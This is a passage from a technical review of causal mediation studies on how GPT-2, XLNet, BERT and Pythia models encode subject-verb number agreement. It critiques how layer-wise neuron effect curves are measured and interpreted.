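| Model | Sum of single-neuron NIEs | NIE of all neurons together | Equivalent logit shift |
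|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

They conclude that neurons combine synergistically, meaning they have more effect together than separately. This is true when effects are measured as relative changes, but the 35 neurons above show the same pattern without interacting in their effect on the logits, because the exponential scale is enough to produce it.

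The table gives some indication of whether the scale is the whole explanation. A neuron's logit shift is never larger than its NIE, because ln(1 + x) is at most x. In DistilGPT-2, the separate shifts could therefore add up to as much as 6.8, more than the 4.9 needed. In GPT-2 Large, they add up to at most 2.1, less than half of the 4.6 needed. Either the neurons in the larger models reinforce one another, or a few prompts with very large shifts dominate the joint effect, and these averages can't show which.

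Summing the logit shifts wouldn't give proper shares either, because residual connections can carry the same value through many layers. If one coordinate carried the whole difference between singular and plural unchanged through 24 layers, overwriting it at any of them would have the full effect, and the sum would count that effect 24 times. Vig and colleagues saw a milder form of this in DistilGPT-2, where some coordinates had similar effects in several successive layers.

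### Pure and total indirect effects

The procedure above starts from the singular run and gives one neuron its plural value. An experimenter could also start from the plural run, restore the neuron's singular value, and measure how much of the shift disappears. Epidemiologists call these the pure and the total indirect effect, and they are the two versions that gave 0 and 1 for Pearl's patient. Despite its name, the total indirect effect is still the effect of a single mediator, not the total effect of the swap.

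As relative changes, the two versions are

pure: y(u; z = z_swap) / y(u) − 1

total: y(u_swap) / y(u_swap; z = z_original) − 1

where u_swap is the swapped prompt and y keeps the same verb forms in the numerator and denominator throughout. The pure version shows whether the neuron's new value is enough to move the model when nothing else has changed. The total version shows how much the full shift depends on the neuron. Finlayson and colleagues, like Vig and colleagues, use the pure version.

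In the example, the neuron's pure effect is 0.2 and the full swap raises y from 0.05 to 30. Now suppose that giving the neuron back its singular value in the plural run lowers y from 30 to 25. The logit shift is 0.18, the same as in the singular run, so the neuron doesn't interact with the others. If y falls to 20 instead, the neuron matters more in the plural run, where the other neurons also have their plural values. The natural direct effect is what the swap achieves while this neuron keeps its singular value, so the three effects are:

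| y in the plural run after resetting the neuron | Direct effect | Pure indirect | Total indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 499 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 399 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The total effect is 599 in both cases, but the direct and pure indirect effects add up to 499.2 and 399.2. Nonlinearity explains only part of the shortfall. In the first row there is no interaction on the logit scale, and the sum still fails because relative changes multiply instead of adding. What does hold in every case is

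1 + total effect = (1 + direct effect) × (1 + total indirect effect)

which gives 500 × 1.2 = 600 in the first row and 400 × 1.5 = 600 in the second. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Ban and colleagues define their effects in this way, which guarantees that the direct and indirect effects of a mediator add up to the total effect, whatever the network does in between. The logarithm isn't enough for this by itself. In the second row, the logarithms of 400 and 1.2 add up to 6.2 instead of the required 6.4, so the indirect effect has to be the total version too.

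Ban and colleagues studied distributivity. If Mia and Lin laughed, then Mia laughed, but if they pushed a rock, they may have done it together. The researchers measured how much more strongly a model rejected the inference to one person when the verb phrase allowed a joint reading. In DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, this difference averaged 0.86 in log odds, and a single neuron had an indirect effect of 0.67, so resetting that neuron alone would remove more than three quarters of the difference. The other neurons' indirect effects need not add up to the remainder, because the formula divides the total between one mediator and everything else, and several neurons can each have an indirect effect close to the total.

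Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects approximately added up to the total effect for attention heads, even with the pure version. They showed that the sum is exact if replacing the mediator changes y by the same amount in both runs, which was roughly true across their pronoun sentences. Their total effects were about 1 or less, and for small changes multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer. The agreement figures are far larger. In the first row of the example, replacing the same neuron changes y by 0.01 in the singular run and by 5 in the plural run.

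The total effect of the swap is the same whether the experimenter starts from "The athlete" or "The athletes", but the pure indirect effect can differ. Starting from "The athletes" replaces y with 1/y, so the pure indirect effect of giving a neuron its singular value equals the total indirect effect for "The athlete". An experiment that averages over both prompts of every pair therefore averages the pure and total indirect effects, even if its formula is for the pure one alone. Reporting results separately for singular and plural subjects would show how much the two effects differ.

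### Natural replacement and setting to zero

An experimenter can also set a component to zero instead of using a value from the swapped prompt. The code for the two methods is almost identical. The demonstration by Wu and colleagues changes zeroing into swapping by using a second prompt as the source instead of a list of zeros.

Natural replacement and zeroing measure different things. If a neuron has the value 4.0 in the singular run and 4.1 in the plural run, natural replacement changes it by 0.1, which is the full effect of the subject's number on it. Zeroing changes it by 4.0, and the measured effect also includes everything else the neuron contributes to the choice of verb. Zeroing can detect a component that the model needs for this prediction even if its value is the same for singular and plural subjects, so a large effect doesn't show that the component carries number.

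Finlayson and colleagues tried both methods on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. With natural replacement, they found no consistent pattern across sentence structures. Most of the larger effects, both positive and negative, were in the upper-middle layers. Head 11-11 had the most consistently positive effects, but they were usually small. Head 10-9 had negative effects in most structures where other words separated the subject from the verb, and no strong effect when the two were adjacent. For most structures, the effects of all the heads summed to nearly zero, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the heads' effects may be noise.

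When Finlayson and colleagues set attention heads to zero, the results were more consistent. Head 0-10 in the first layer had a strong effect in every structure. This head always attended to the second word of the prompt, and head 2-8 always attended to the fifth. They conclude that attention in the lower layers may contribute to agreement mainly through the positions of important words rather than sentence structure. In the uppermost layers, zeroing had consistently positive effects except in sentences with adverbs, but no single head stood out. They suggest that more abstract structural information may be present there, spread over many heads.

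Attention may still be important for agreement even though natural replacement showed no pattern. In the gender study, the mediator was a head's attention weights. If the agreement study used the same mediator, a head that attended to the subject equally in both prompts would have an NIE of zero. That head could still carry the subject's number to the end of the prompt, because it collects different information from "athlete" than from "athletes" even when the weights are the same. Testing for this would require replacing the head's output instead of its weights.

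The strong effect of zeroing head 0-10 does not show that the head handles number. In "The athlete", the second word is the subject, and a model that loses information from that word may do worse for many reasons. Pearl argued that holding a mediator at a constant value can't isolate the indirect path, though Finlayson and colleagues describe the zeroing result as a controlled indirect effect in his sense. Zeroing compares the model with a damaged version of itself on the same prompt, so the subject's number never changes.

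## Layer-wise curves in GPT-2 and other models

GPT-2 Medium has 25,600 natural indirect effects (NIEs) for each sentence structure, one per neuron. To show where in the model the large ones are, Finlayson and colleagues average the highest 5% of NIEs in each layer and plot the averages by layer. Each average covers 38 neurons in GPT-2 Small, 51 in GPT-2 Medium and 80 in GPT-2 XL. With the embeddings as layer 0, the curve has 7 points for DistilGPT-2 and 49 for GPT-2 XL.

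### What the top 5% leaves out

Suppose that a layer has 1,000 neurons and that the 50 with the highest NIE are all at 0.2. The curve's height at this layer is then 0.2, whatever the other 950 neurons do:

| The other 950 neurons | Mean of the top 5% | Mean of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| 50 at −0.17, the rest at 0 | 0.2 | 0.0015 |
| All at 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0195 |

In the second row, 50 neurons push the model towards the wrong verb about as strongly as the top 50 push it towards the right one. If the logit shifts add, replacing all of this layer's neurons together would hardly change the model's preference. The curve would look the same as for a layer with no opposing neurons.

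Using the same prompts to choose the neurons and to average their effects also biases the curve upwards. Suppose every neuron in a layer has a true mean effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. Over 300 prompts, the standard error of each neuron's mean is about 0.006. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest 5% of these means average about two standard errors, or 0.012, so the layer gets a positive value by chance alone. Choosing the neurons on half of the prompts and averaging their effects on the other half avoids this bias.

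Finlayson and colleagues also drew the curves with all neurons instead of the top 5%. The curves were lower but kept their shape, so selection alone probably didn't produce the peaks. Negative effects are also unlikely to be concentrated in a few layers, because the all-neuron curve would then dip there. Opposing neurons could still be equally common in every layer, since that would lower the whole curve without changing its shape. And because relative changes favour increases, a few large positive effects can still outweigh many negative ones in the average.

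The top 5% of neurons are selected separately for each layer and each structure. Equal heights at two neighbouring layers, or identical curves for two structures, may therefore come from the same coordinates or from different ones. Determining whether the same neurons recur requires comparing the lists of selected neurons.

### Two shapes in GPT-2

Finlayson and colleagues expected the effects to peak in the upper-middle layers, because earlier probing studies had found the most information about sentence structure there. They were right only for some structures. When the verb directly follows its subject, the curve keeps rising towards the top of the model. When anything stands between them, the curve has one peak at layer 0 and a more noticeable one in the upper-middle layers, then drops sharply to zero in the uppermost layers.

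The six structures make it possible to tell which property of the prompt goes with which shape:

| Prompt | Attractor | Subject directly before verb | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete | no | yes | rises to the top |
| The friend that the lawyers | yes | yes | rises to the top |
| The kids gently | no | no | two peaks, then zero |
| The father openly and deliberately | no | no | two peaks, then zero |
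| The mother behind the cars | yes | no | two peaks, then zero |
| The farmer that the parents love | yes | no | two peaks, then zero |

Attractors can't explain the difference between the two shapes, because they occur with both. Prompt length can't explain it either, since "The friend that the lawyers" is longer than "The kids gently" but has the same shape as "The athlete". A single adverb is enough to change the curve, and Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the presence of any separation between subject and verb matters more than its length. Leaving out "that" in the relative clauses didn't appreciably change the curve's shape or height, even though it had affected how strongly GPT-2 Medium preferred the right verb.

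Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two shapes as a sign of two mechanisms, one for short-range and one for long-range agreement. They cite a similar division that Lakretz and colleagues found in an older kind of network. But when the subject and verb are adjacent, the subject is also the last word of the prompt, the position from which GPT-2 predicts the verb. That might also affect the curve, so the difference in shape doesn't by itself require two mechanisms.

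### Larger models and random weights

The two shapes appeared in all five sizes of GPT-2. In every structure, larger models had lower peaks that extended over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues infer that smaller models encode agreement in fewer neurons with stronger effects, while larger models distribute it over more neurons.

They give the opposite interpretation for long-range curves, which peak lower than short-range ones. They say this may mean that the information is in fewer neurons when words separate subject and verb. The height of the curve isn't enough to tell whether fewer neurons are active or their effects are weaker. An average of 0.2 over 51 neurons could come from 51 neurons at 0.2, or from 10 neurons at about 1 and 41 at zero. Estimating the number of neurons requires the distribution of effects within the layer.

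Averaging the top 5% of neurons in each layer also makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. Suppose that 20 neurons in a layer each have an NIE of 0.5 and the rest have none. The average is then 0.26 in GPT-2 Small, where the top 5% is 38 neurons, and 0.125 in GPT-2 XL, where it is 80. The larger model's curve is about half as high even though the same number of neurons have the same effects. The widths of peaks are also hard to compare, because a peak that spans a quarter of the network covers 3 layers in GPT-2 Small and 12 in GPT-2 XL. Plotting each layer's summed effects against relative depth would remove both differences.

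As a control, Finlayson and colleagues plotted the curves for copies of GPT-2 with random weights. In every structure, the effects peaked at layer 0 and stayed close to zero in the layers above, and even the peak may have been too small to be meaningful. They conclude that most of the effect in the trained models comes from training, not from the architecture.

The comparison with random models is convincing evidence that training accounts for the height of the curves. It also accounts for the rise towards the top in short-range agreement and the upper-middle peak in long-range agreement, since the random models have neither. The peak at layer 0 is less clear because trained and random models both have one. Training evidently makes it much larger, but its location could partly come from the architecture. Dividing each curve by the model's total effect would help here, because a model with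 almost no total effect can hardly have large indirect effects.

### Transformer-XL and XLNet

Transformer-XL, like GPT-2, learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. The curves for its 18-layer version had the same two shapes as GPT-2's, one when the subject was next to the verb and the other when words separated them. Its total effects were much smaller than GPT-2's, so this pattern doesn't seem to depend on how strongly a model prefers the right verb.

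In the 12-layer version of XLNet, the curves for all structures resembled GPT-2's long-range curve and approached zero in the last layer, even when subject and verb were adjacent. During training, XLNet predicts the tokens of a text in many different orders. Finlayson and colleagues conjecture that this regularizes the model by constraining what it learns, and keeps it from developing separate mechanisms for neighbouring and distant words.

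They had predicted, for the same reason, that XLNet's curves would be similar across structures, which counts in the conjecture's favour. They also predicted that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL would have a different curve for each structure, but found two groups instead. The evidence from XLNet comes from only one model, which differs from GPT-2 in several ways. XLNet reads the test prompts from left to right as GPT-2 does, but it uses a different scheme to control which positions can attend to which. Testing the conjecture would require training two copies of one architecture on the same text, one with permuted prediction orders and one without.

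### Masked models and other languages

Mueller and colleagues extended the experiment in 2022 to models that fill in masked words and to languages other than English. They translated the prompts into French, German, Dutch and Finnish and used up to 200 sentences for each structure. Two of their models were multilingual: XGLM, a 24-layer model that predicts the next token, and multilingual BERT, a 12-layer masked model. The others were monolingual masked models: BERT (English), CamemBERT (French), GermanBERT, BERTje (Dutch) and FinnishBERT. In the prompts for masked models, a mask replaces the verb and the sentence continues after it, as in "The doctor near the cars [MASK] it".

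The languages are fairly close to one another, which Mueller and colleagues consider an advantage because if related languages didn't share a pattern, distant ones would be unlikely to. Finnish is the exception, the only one of the five outside the Indo-European family. It also mainly uses postpositions, so the Finnish for "the aunt near the trees understands" has the word order "aunt trees near understands". The attractor still comes between the subject and the verb.

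In every language, and in both kinds of model, the curve for short-range agreement differed from the curves for long-range agreement. Multilingual models had similar curves for the same structure in different languages, while those of monolingual models varied more between languages. In multilingual BERT, Finnish had curves similar to those of the other languages, even though it marks case explicitly. Languages with explicit case marking, such as Finnish and German, might have been expected to differ from the rest, because case endings help to identify the subject and models tend to do better on agreement in these languages.

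Mueller and colleagues conclude that monolingual models handle agreement in different layers depending on the language, whereas a multilingual model uses the same layers for every language, though not necessarily the same neurons. Their conclusion about monolingual models is weaker than the one about the multilingual model. A multilingual model is a single network, so its curves for French and German differ only because of the prompts. GermanBERT and CamemBERT also differ in their training text, tokenizer and random starting weights, and CamemBERT follows the training recipe of a later variant of BERT. Any of these differences could move a peak. Comparing several models of the same language, trained from different random starting weights, would show how much of the variation has nothing to do with language.

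The multilingual prompts also can't separate the effect of distance from that of attractors. Mueller and colleagues kept three of the six structures: simple agreement, agreement across a prepositional phrase and agreement across an object relative clause. Only the two long-range structures contain an attractor. Only the 2021 English prompts with adverbs show that separating the subject from the verb without an attractor is enough to change the curve. Repeating the adverb prompts in the other four languages would be a simple way to distinguish the two effects there.

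The second set of prompts, with shorter and more common words, changed the curves of the monolingual models only at layer 11 of CamemBERT, where the effects were much larger than in any other layer. If layer 0 is the embeddings, layer 11 is the second-to-last layer. A few prompts with very small starting ratios may have caused these large effects.

The masked models are also relevant to the conjecture about XLNet. They use words on both sides of the verb, as XLNet learns to do, but they receive the words in their normal order, and their curves have more than one shape. Context from both sides is therefore not enough to produce XLNet's single shape. This result is compatible with an explanation based on word order.

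Mueller and colleagues are more cautious than the 2021 study about the number of mechanisms. They say their results don't settle whether a model has two separate mechanisms for agreement or encodes agreement in one way and uses it differently depending on the structure of the input.

### Neuron-level work since 2022

These curves come from small models. XGLM has 564 million parameters, and GPT-2 XL, the largest, has about 1.5 billion. Nobody seems to have published the same curves for language models from 2025 or 2026. Recently, researchers studying agreement at the neuron level have mostly looked for a small set of neurons that together control the choice of verb.

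The closest to a follow-up comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model from 2023, mainly on prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". Their neurons are the units inside the feed-forward blocks, 8,192 per layer, and they scored these separately at each token position with a gradient method before testing the best candidates by intervention. They ended up with 18 neurons and one attention head:

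| Position | Components | Layers (counted from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 10 neurons | 1 to 12 |
| From subject to last word | 1 attention head | 13 |
| Last word | 8 neurons | 14 and 15 |

To test this set, Yao and colleagues replaced all its values with those from the swapped prompt. The average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms fell from 3.48 to −2.29, compared with −3.48 when the subject was swapped. The set's joint indirect effect on the logit scale is therefore 83% of the total effect. Unlike a layer-wise curve, the result also includes each component's position, so it shows where number information leaves the subject and where it arrives.

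The same set produced 78% of the shift when subject and verb were adjacent, in a test of only 32 pairs of prompts. This is some evidence against entirely separate mechanisms for short-range and long-range agreement, at least in this model. But the set failed when the prompts had an adverb appended, whereas in GPT-2, prompts with adverbs and prompts with prepositional phrases have the same kind of curve. The two studies use different models and different kinds of neuron, so their results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that curves with the same shape involve the same neurons.

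Yao and colleagues also followed Pythia-1B through training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the model chose the right verb for both members of a pair in 99.0% of cases, and two heads in layer 15 carried most of the number information. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training, when accuracy was 94.8%. The layer where a model handles agreement can therefore change while its behaviour stays nearly the same, so a curve from one finished model may partly depend on when training stopped.

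Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption that each coordinate of a model's vector has its own meaning. A linear system can store the same concepts along different directions without changing its outputs. The choice of directions does, however, affect the height of the curves. Suppose that one coordinate in a layer of GPT-2 Medium carries a logit shift of 5 and the others carry none. Its NIE is 147, and the average over the top 51 neurons is 2.9. If a network that makes the same predictions spreads this shift evenly over 100 coordinates, each has an NIE of 0.05. The average is then also 0.05, so the curve is more than 50 times lower.

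Solinsky and Pakhomov note that nonlinear functions act on each feed-forward unit separately, which to some extent encourages a network to concentrate meaning in single units. These units are therefore better candidates for study than the coordinates of a layer's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard agreement benchmark. By their measure, such neurons describe the computation as compactly as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's vectors as short lists of active features.

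Solinsky and Pakhomov use such features. In Pythia-70M, removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, while the corresponding singular features had less effect. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of that mark. Yao and colleagues' subject neurons fit this pattern. They have high values for plural nouns, but their values for singular nouns are like those for words that aren't nouns. This is hard to reconcile with Finlayson and colleagues' suggestion that the plural verb is GPT-2's default, unless the models differ. Separate curves for singular and plural subjects would help show whether they do.

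For larger models, the available evidence concerns directions instead of neurons. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tests three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Reversing the last token's vector along a single axis makes the models produce verbs of the wrong number but leaves the rest of the text mostly unchanged.

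## Why the curves have the shapes they do

The two curves in GPT-2 might differ because the model has two agreement mechanisms, as Finlayson and colleagues conclude, or only because of where the changed neuron is relative to the prediction. GPT-2 predicts the verb at the last word of the prompt, which is the subject in short-range but not long-range agreement.

### Which token position the experimenter changes

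Finlayson and colleagues do not say at which token position they changed the neurons, and neither do Mueller and colleagues in their main text. Both studies follow the method of Vig and colleagues, who changed neurons at the profession word, the word their swap replaces. In an agreement prompt, the corresponding word is the subject.

The long-range curves also provide some evidence, because their values at the embedding and the last layer depend on the position. "The mother behind the cars" and "The mothers behind the cars" both end in "cars", so the embedding of the last word is the same in both runs. Overwriting one of its coordinates replaces a value with itself, so the NIE is exactly 0. The last layer's vector at "mother" can't affect the verb, because no attention block comes after it and GPT-2 computes the verb's probability only from the vector at "cars". The NIE there is also exactly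 0.

| Position of the changed neuron | NIE at the embeddings | NIE at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("mother") | usually not 0 | exactly 0 |
| Last word ("cars") | exactly 0 | usually not 0 |
| All positions at once | usually not 0 | usually not 0 |
| Published long-range curves | a peak | 0 |

The subject's position is the only place to make the replacement that fits both ends of the published curves. This is good evidence but not proof, since it treats a plotted value as exactly zero and assumes that layer 0 is the embeddings. The code that Finlayson and colleagues released would confirm or rule out this position, because it has to specify where the replacement is made. The argument below holds only if the replacement is made at the subject's position.

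This reading also fits the finding that the different structures share almost none of their top 5% of neurons in the highest layer. If the true effects there are all zero, rounding errors decide which neurons rank highest, and two random selections of 5% share only about 5% of their members. This can't explain a low overlap between the two structures with adjacent subject and verb, because their effects in the highest layer are large.

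### What each layer can still change

In a long-range prompt, overwriting a coordinate of the subject's vector after layer 20 of GPT-2 Medium can affect the prediction only through the attention blocks of layers 21 to 24. One attention block remains after layer 23, and none after layer 24. Each point on the long-range curve shows how strongly the remaining attention blocks respond to a change in one coordinate of the subject's vector.

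The architecture forces only the last point to be zero. If the curve is already near zero a few layers earlier, that is a result of training and suggests that the heads above those layers read little number information from the subject.

In a short-range prompt, GPT-2 makes its prediction from the changed vector. Residual connections carry the change upwards from any layer, and a change in the last layer acts on the logits almost directly. The difference between the two curves at the top layer therefore follows from the architecture. This holds whether the experimenter overwrites a layer's whole output or only that of its feed-forward block, because both come after the layer's attention block.

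An invented model shows that one mechanism can produce both kinds of curve. It has four layers. Coordinate A of a noun's vector is −1 for a singular noun and 1 for a plural one. In layer 3, an attention head finds the subject, wherever it is, and copies A into coordinate B of the last word's vector. The logit difference between the plural and the singular verb form is three times B, so swapping the subject always shifts it by 6. Overwriting the most effective coordinate at the subject's position gives these shifts:

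| Prompt | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The athlete gently | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In "The athlete", the most effective coordinate at "athlete" is A up to layer 2 and B from layer 3 onwards. In "The athlete gently", the head writes B at "gently", so measurements at "athlete" don't detect it. The curve therefore stays high for the first prompt and drops to zero for the second, even though the model processes both in the same way.

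This account also explains why a single adverb is enough to change the curve in GPT-2, because the model then no longer predicts the verb at the subject's position, just as with a relative clause. "The friend that the lawyers" has the same kind of curve as "The athlete" because the subject of the next verb, "lawyers", is the last word.

The invented model doesn't reproduce the steady rise of GPT-2's short-range curve. In a short-range prompt, the subject is the last word, and the words before it are the same in both runs. Replacing the subject's whole vector after any layer therefore reproduces the swapped run exactly, and the effect equals the total effect at every layer. So the rise doesn't show that the upper layers contain more information about number. If the experimenter overwrites coordinates of the layer's whole output, the rise can only mean that changing a single coordinate has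 more influence in higher layers. One possible reason is that a change near the output affects the logits before later layers can combine it with coordinates that still have their singular values. If the experimenter overwrites only the feed-forward block's output, the rise would mean that the upper blocks contribute more to the choice of verb.

Number information must still be present in the layers where the long-range curve dips between its two peaks. Any difference between singular and plural in the subject's upper-layer vector must come from its own lower-layer vectors, because no earlier word differs between the runs. The information may be spread over more coordinates where the curve dips, or have an effect there only when several coordinates change together.

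### XLNet and masked models

XLNet is designed to predict a word from a separate vector that encodes the word's position but not its identity. This vector receives information from the other words through attention. If the agreement test used XLNet this way, the model never predicts the verb from the subject's position, even when the prompt is just "The athlete". The last layer's vectors for the prompt words then do not affect the verb prediction, so every curve must end at zero.

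The separate target position explains why XLNet's curves approach zero in the last layer, without any assumption about training. The curves are therefore not much evidence for the conjecture by Finlayson and colleagues that training on many word orders gave XLNet a single mechanism, though the conjecture may still be true.

The curves are harder to explain in masked models. In "The doctor near the cars [MASK] it", BERT predicts the verb at the mask, which is a separate token after the subject even in simple agreement. So if neurons are changed at the subject, the NIE at the last layer must be exactly zero for both short-range and long-range agreement. Yet Mueller and colleagues report two distinct shapes in masked models as well.

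If neurons are changed only at the subject, both curves must end at zero, but they can have different heights or peaks in the lower and middle layers. A short-range curve that stayed high at the last layer would mean that neurons were changed at other positions. CamemBERT's unusually large effects at layer 11 are consistent with changes only at the subject, because the attention block of layer 12 can still pass on a change made after layer 11.

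If Mueller and colleagues did change neurons at the subject, their masked models are better evidence than GPT-2 for a real difference between short-range and long-range agreement, because the subject and the prediction are at separate positions in all the prompts, which removes this confound. But the difference still wouldn't require two mechanisms. An attention head might copy the number of a neighbouring noun in an earlier layer than that of a distant one. In the long-range example, the number of "doctor" could also be copied to "near", "the" and "cars", and from there to the mask, while simple agreement has no words between the subject and the mask. Either possibility would change the layers in which the subject's vector matters. The attractor could also affect the curve, since these long-range prompts all contain one.

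### One mechanism or two

On the two-mechanism account, a model uses some components when the subject is next to its verb and others when it is further away. The components should therefore differ even when short-range and long-range agreement are compared at equivalent positions. The published curves don't show that comparison if they come from the subject's position, because GPT-2 chooses the verb there in short-range prompts but not in long-range ones.

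Mueller and colleagues leave open the alternative that the model has a single encoding of agreement, which it uses in different ways. They cite findings by Meng and colleagues (2022) suggesting that the parts of a model involved in storing a fact differ from those involved in outputting it. They propose using similar methods on agreement to decide between the two accounts.

On a more specific account, number starts out at the subject's position, and attention moves it to the position where GPT-2 predicts the verb, mainly in the middle layers. The structures then differ in whether number has to move. It does after "The mother behind the cars", but not after "The athlete", where the two positions are the same.

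Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. If the attention head that moves the number is included, long-range agreement could be said to have its own mechanism. It is more useful to ask whether the two kinds of agreement share everything else, especially how the model stores the noun's number and how it turns that number into a verb form. Yao and colleagues' circuit in Pythia-1B produced most of the shift in both cases, which suggests that the two kinds of agreement share much of the rest.

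### Evidence from interventions at known positions

Several studies of BERT state exactly which positions they changed. They show which positions carry grammatical number at each layer, but they don't reproduce the NIE curves because they alter directions in the model's vectors instead of single neurons.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, looked for directions that separate singular from plural subjects in the 12-layer BERT. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors at the subject, took its weights as the first direction, removed that direction from the data and trained another classifier on what remained. Repeating this gave up to eight perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on. They then changed a vector h, whose coordinate along bⱼ is λⱼ, as follows:

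h_new = h − α (λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₈b₈)

Setting α = 1 removes the number information that the classifiers found. Setting α = 2 produces a mirror image that should encode the opposite number. The main results use α = 5, which makes each coordinate −4 times its original value.

The test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and a masked "is" or "are". Hao and Linzen changed BERT's vectors at one layer, either at every position or only at the subject. At layer 8, changing every position lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, so BERT mostly chose the wrong verb. Changing only the subject lowered it to 57.5%.

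The average combines two kinds of sentence with very different results. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the main verb should be singular. Changing the subject's vector alone in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular, and changing the subject's vector alone had no effect.

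In layers 10 to 12, the directions learned from subjects had no effect at any position. Hao and Linzen then learned new directions from the vectors at the main verb's position. Changing the masked verb's vector along these directions at layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6%. In sentences without a second cue, number therefore seems to stay at the subject's position through the lower and middle layers and to be at the verb's position by the top layers. Hao and Linzen repeated the main experiment on 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights and got similar results.

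A curve measured at the subject of such a sentence should stay above zero into the middle layers and then fall to zero. GPT-2's long-range curves end roughly this way. These results support the transfer account of long-range agreement, but every test sentence had a relative clause, so we can't tell from the results whether BERT handles short-range agreement differently.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used a similar technique to remove number information from BERT rather than reverse it, and tested it on sentences from Wikipedia. They found that the information moves from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

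This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero accuracy Hao and Linzen found when they changed only the subject's vector at layer 6. If other words already held the number by then, their vectors should have kept the prediction correct. Part of the difference may come from the sentences, since real text often has further cues to number, such as "these" or a second verb. The strength of the intervention may also matter, because a subject vector with four times the usual signal, for the wrong number, could overwhelm weaker copies of the right number elsewhere. Replacing the subject's vector with its natural value from the swapped sentence would avoid this problem.

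Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number in separate sets of directions for nouns and verbs. This raises a doubt about Hao and Linzen's conclusion that, in sentences like "The author that admires the teachers is happy", number had spread beyond "author" and "admires". They concluded this because changing both words still had no effect. But they had learned the directions from subjects, which are nouns, so changing "admires" along them may have left its number intact. BERT could then still read the right number from it.

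If GPT-2 also encodes the number of nouns and verbs separately, this would help explain its two curves. In "The athlete", the last word's vector has to encode the number of the noun the model has just read and, in higher layers, the number of the verb it's about to predict. In "The mother behind the cars", the vector at "mother" has to encode only the noun's number, and the verb's number appears at "cars". The top of the short-range curve would then reflect the coding of the verb, which the long-range curve doesn't measure.

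A transfer account must also explain how the model finds the right noun. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, studied this at the masked verb. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the verb is outside the relative clause and agrees with "skater". They changed the mask's vector to represent the masked word as inside the clause, where a verb would agree with "officers". They had learned the directions for this change from past-tense sentences, where most English verbs don't show number, so the change was unlikely to alter number directly.

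In the 12-layer BERT, making this change in the middle layers raised the average probability of the wrong verb, by up to 14 percentage points at layer 7. It had no significant effect in sentences without an attractor, where confusing the two clauses shouldn't matter. Classifiers could predict clause membership from the vectors of every layer, but Ravfogel and colleagues found the expected effect on the verb only in layers 5 to 8. These are mostly the layers in which Lasri and colleagues place the transfer. It's plausible that the clause membership encoded in the mask's vector determines which noun's number is transferred to it, and that changing it later has no effect because the number has already arrived. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

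*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) is mainly about how Pythia models, which read from left to right, learn to complete sentences with the right person's name. It also includes an agreement test with prompts of the form "The [subject] near the [attractor]". Replacing the vector at the attractor with the one from a matched control prompt raised the agreement score by 0.020 early in training and 0.022 at the end, so the attractor's vector seems to interfere slightly with the right choice throughout training.

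This experiment doesn't show whether the subject's number passes through the attractor's position on its way to the verb. To test that, the experimenter would keep the attractor the same, swap the subject, and copy the attractor's vector from the swapped run into the original one. Any effect would then come from number information that the attractor's vector had picked up from the subject.

### Measuring every layer at every position

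Making the same replacement at every position and layer would show where information about grammatical number goes. For "The mother behind the cars" in GPT-2 Medium, the experimenter would replace one whole vector per run with its value from the swapped prompt and record the shift in the logit difference. The prompt has five positions and the model has 25 levels, including the embeddings, so this would take 125 runs per prompt, compared with 25,600 to test single neurons at one position.

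The architecture fixes some of the results, so they can serve as checks. The effect at "mother" must start at the full shift and end at zero, and the effect at "cars" must start at zero and end at the full shift. The experiment shows how the effect changes between these endpoints. If attention moves number information directly from "mother" to "cars", the effect should disappear from "mother" and appear at "cars" over the same layers. If the information travels through other words, "behind" or the second "the" should have an effect in the intermediate layers.

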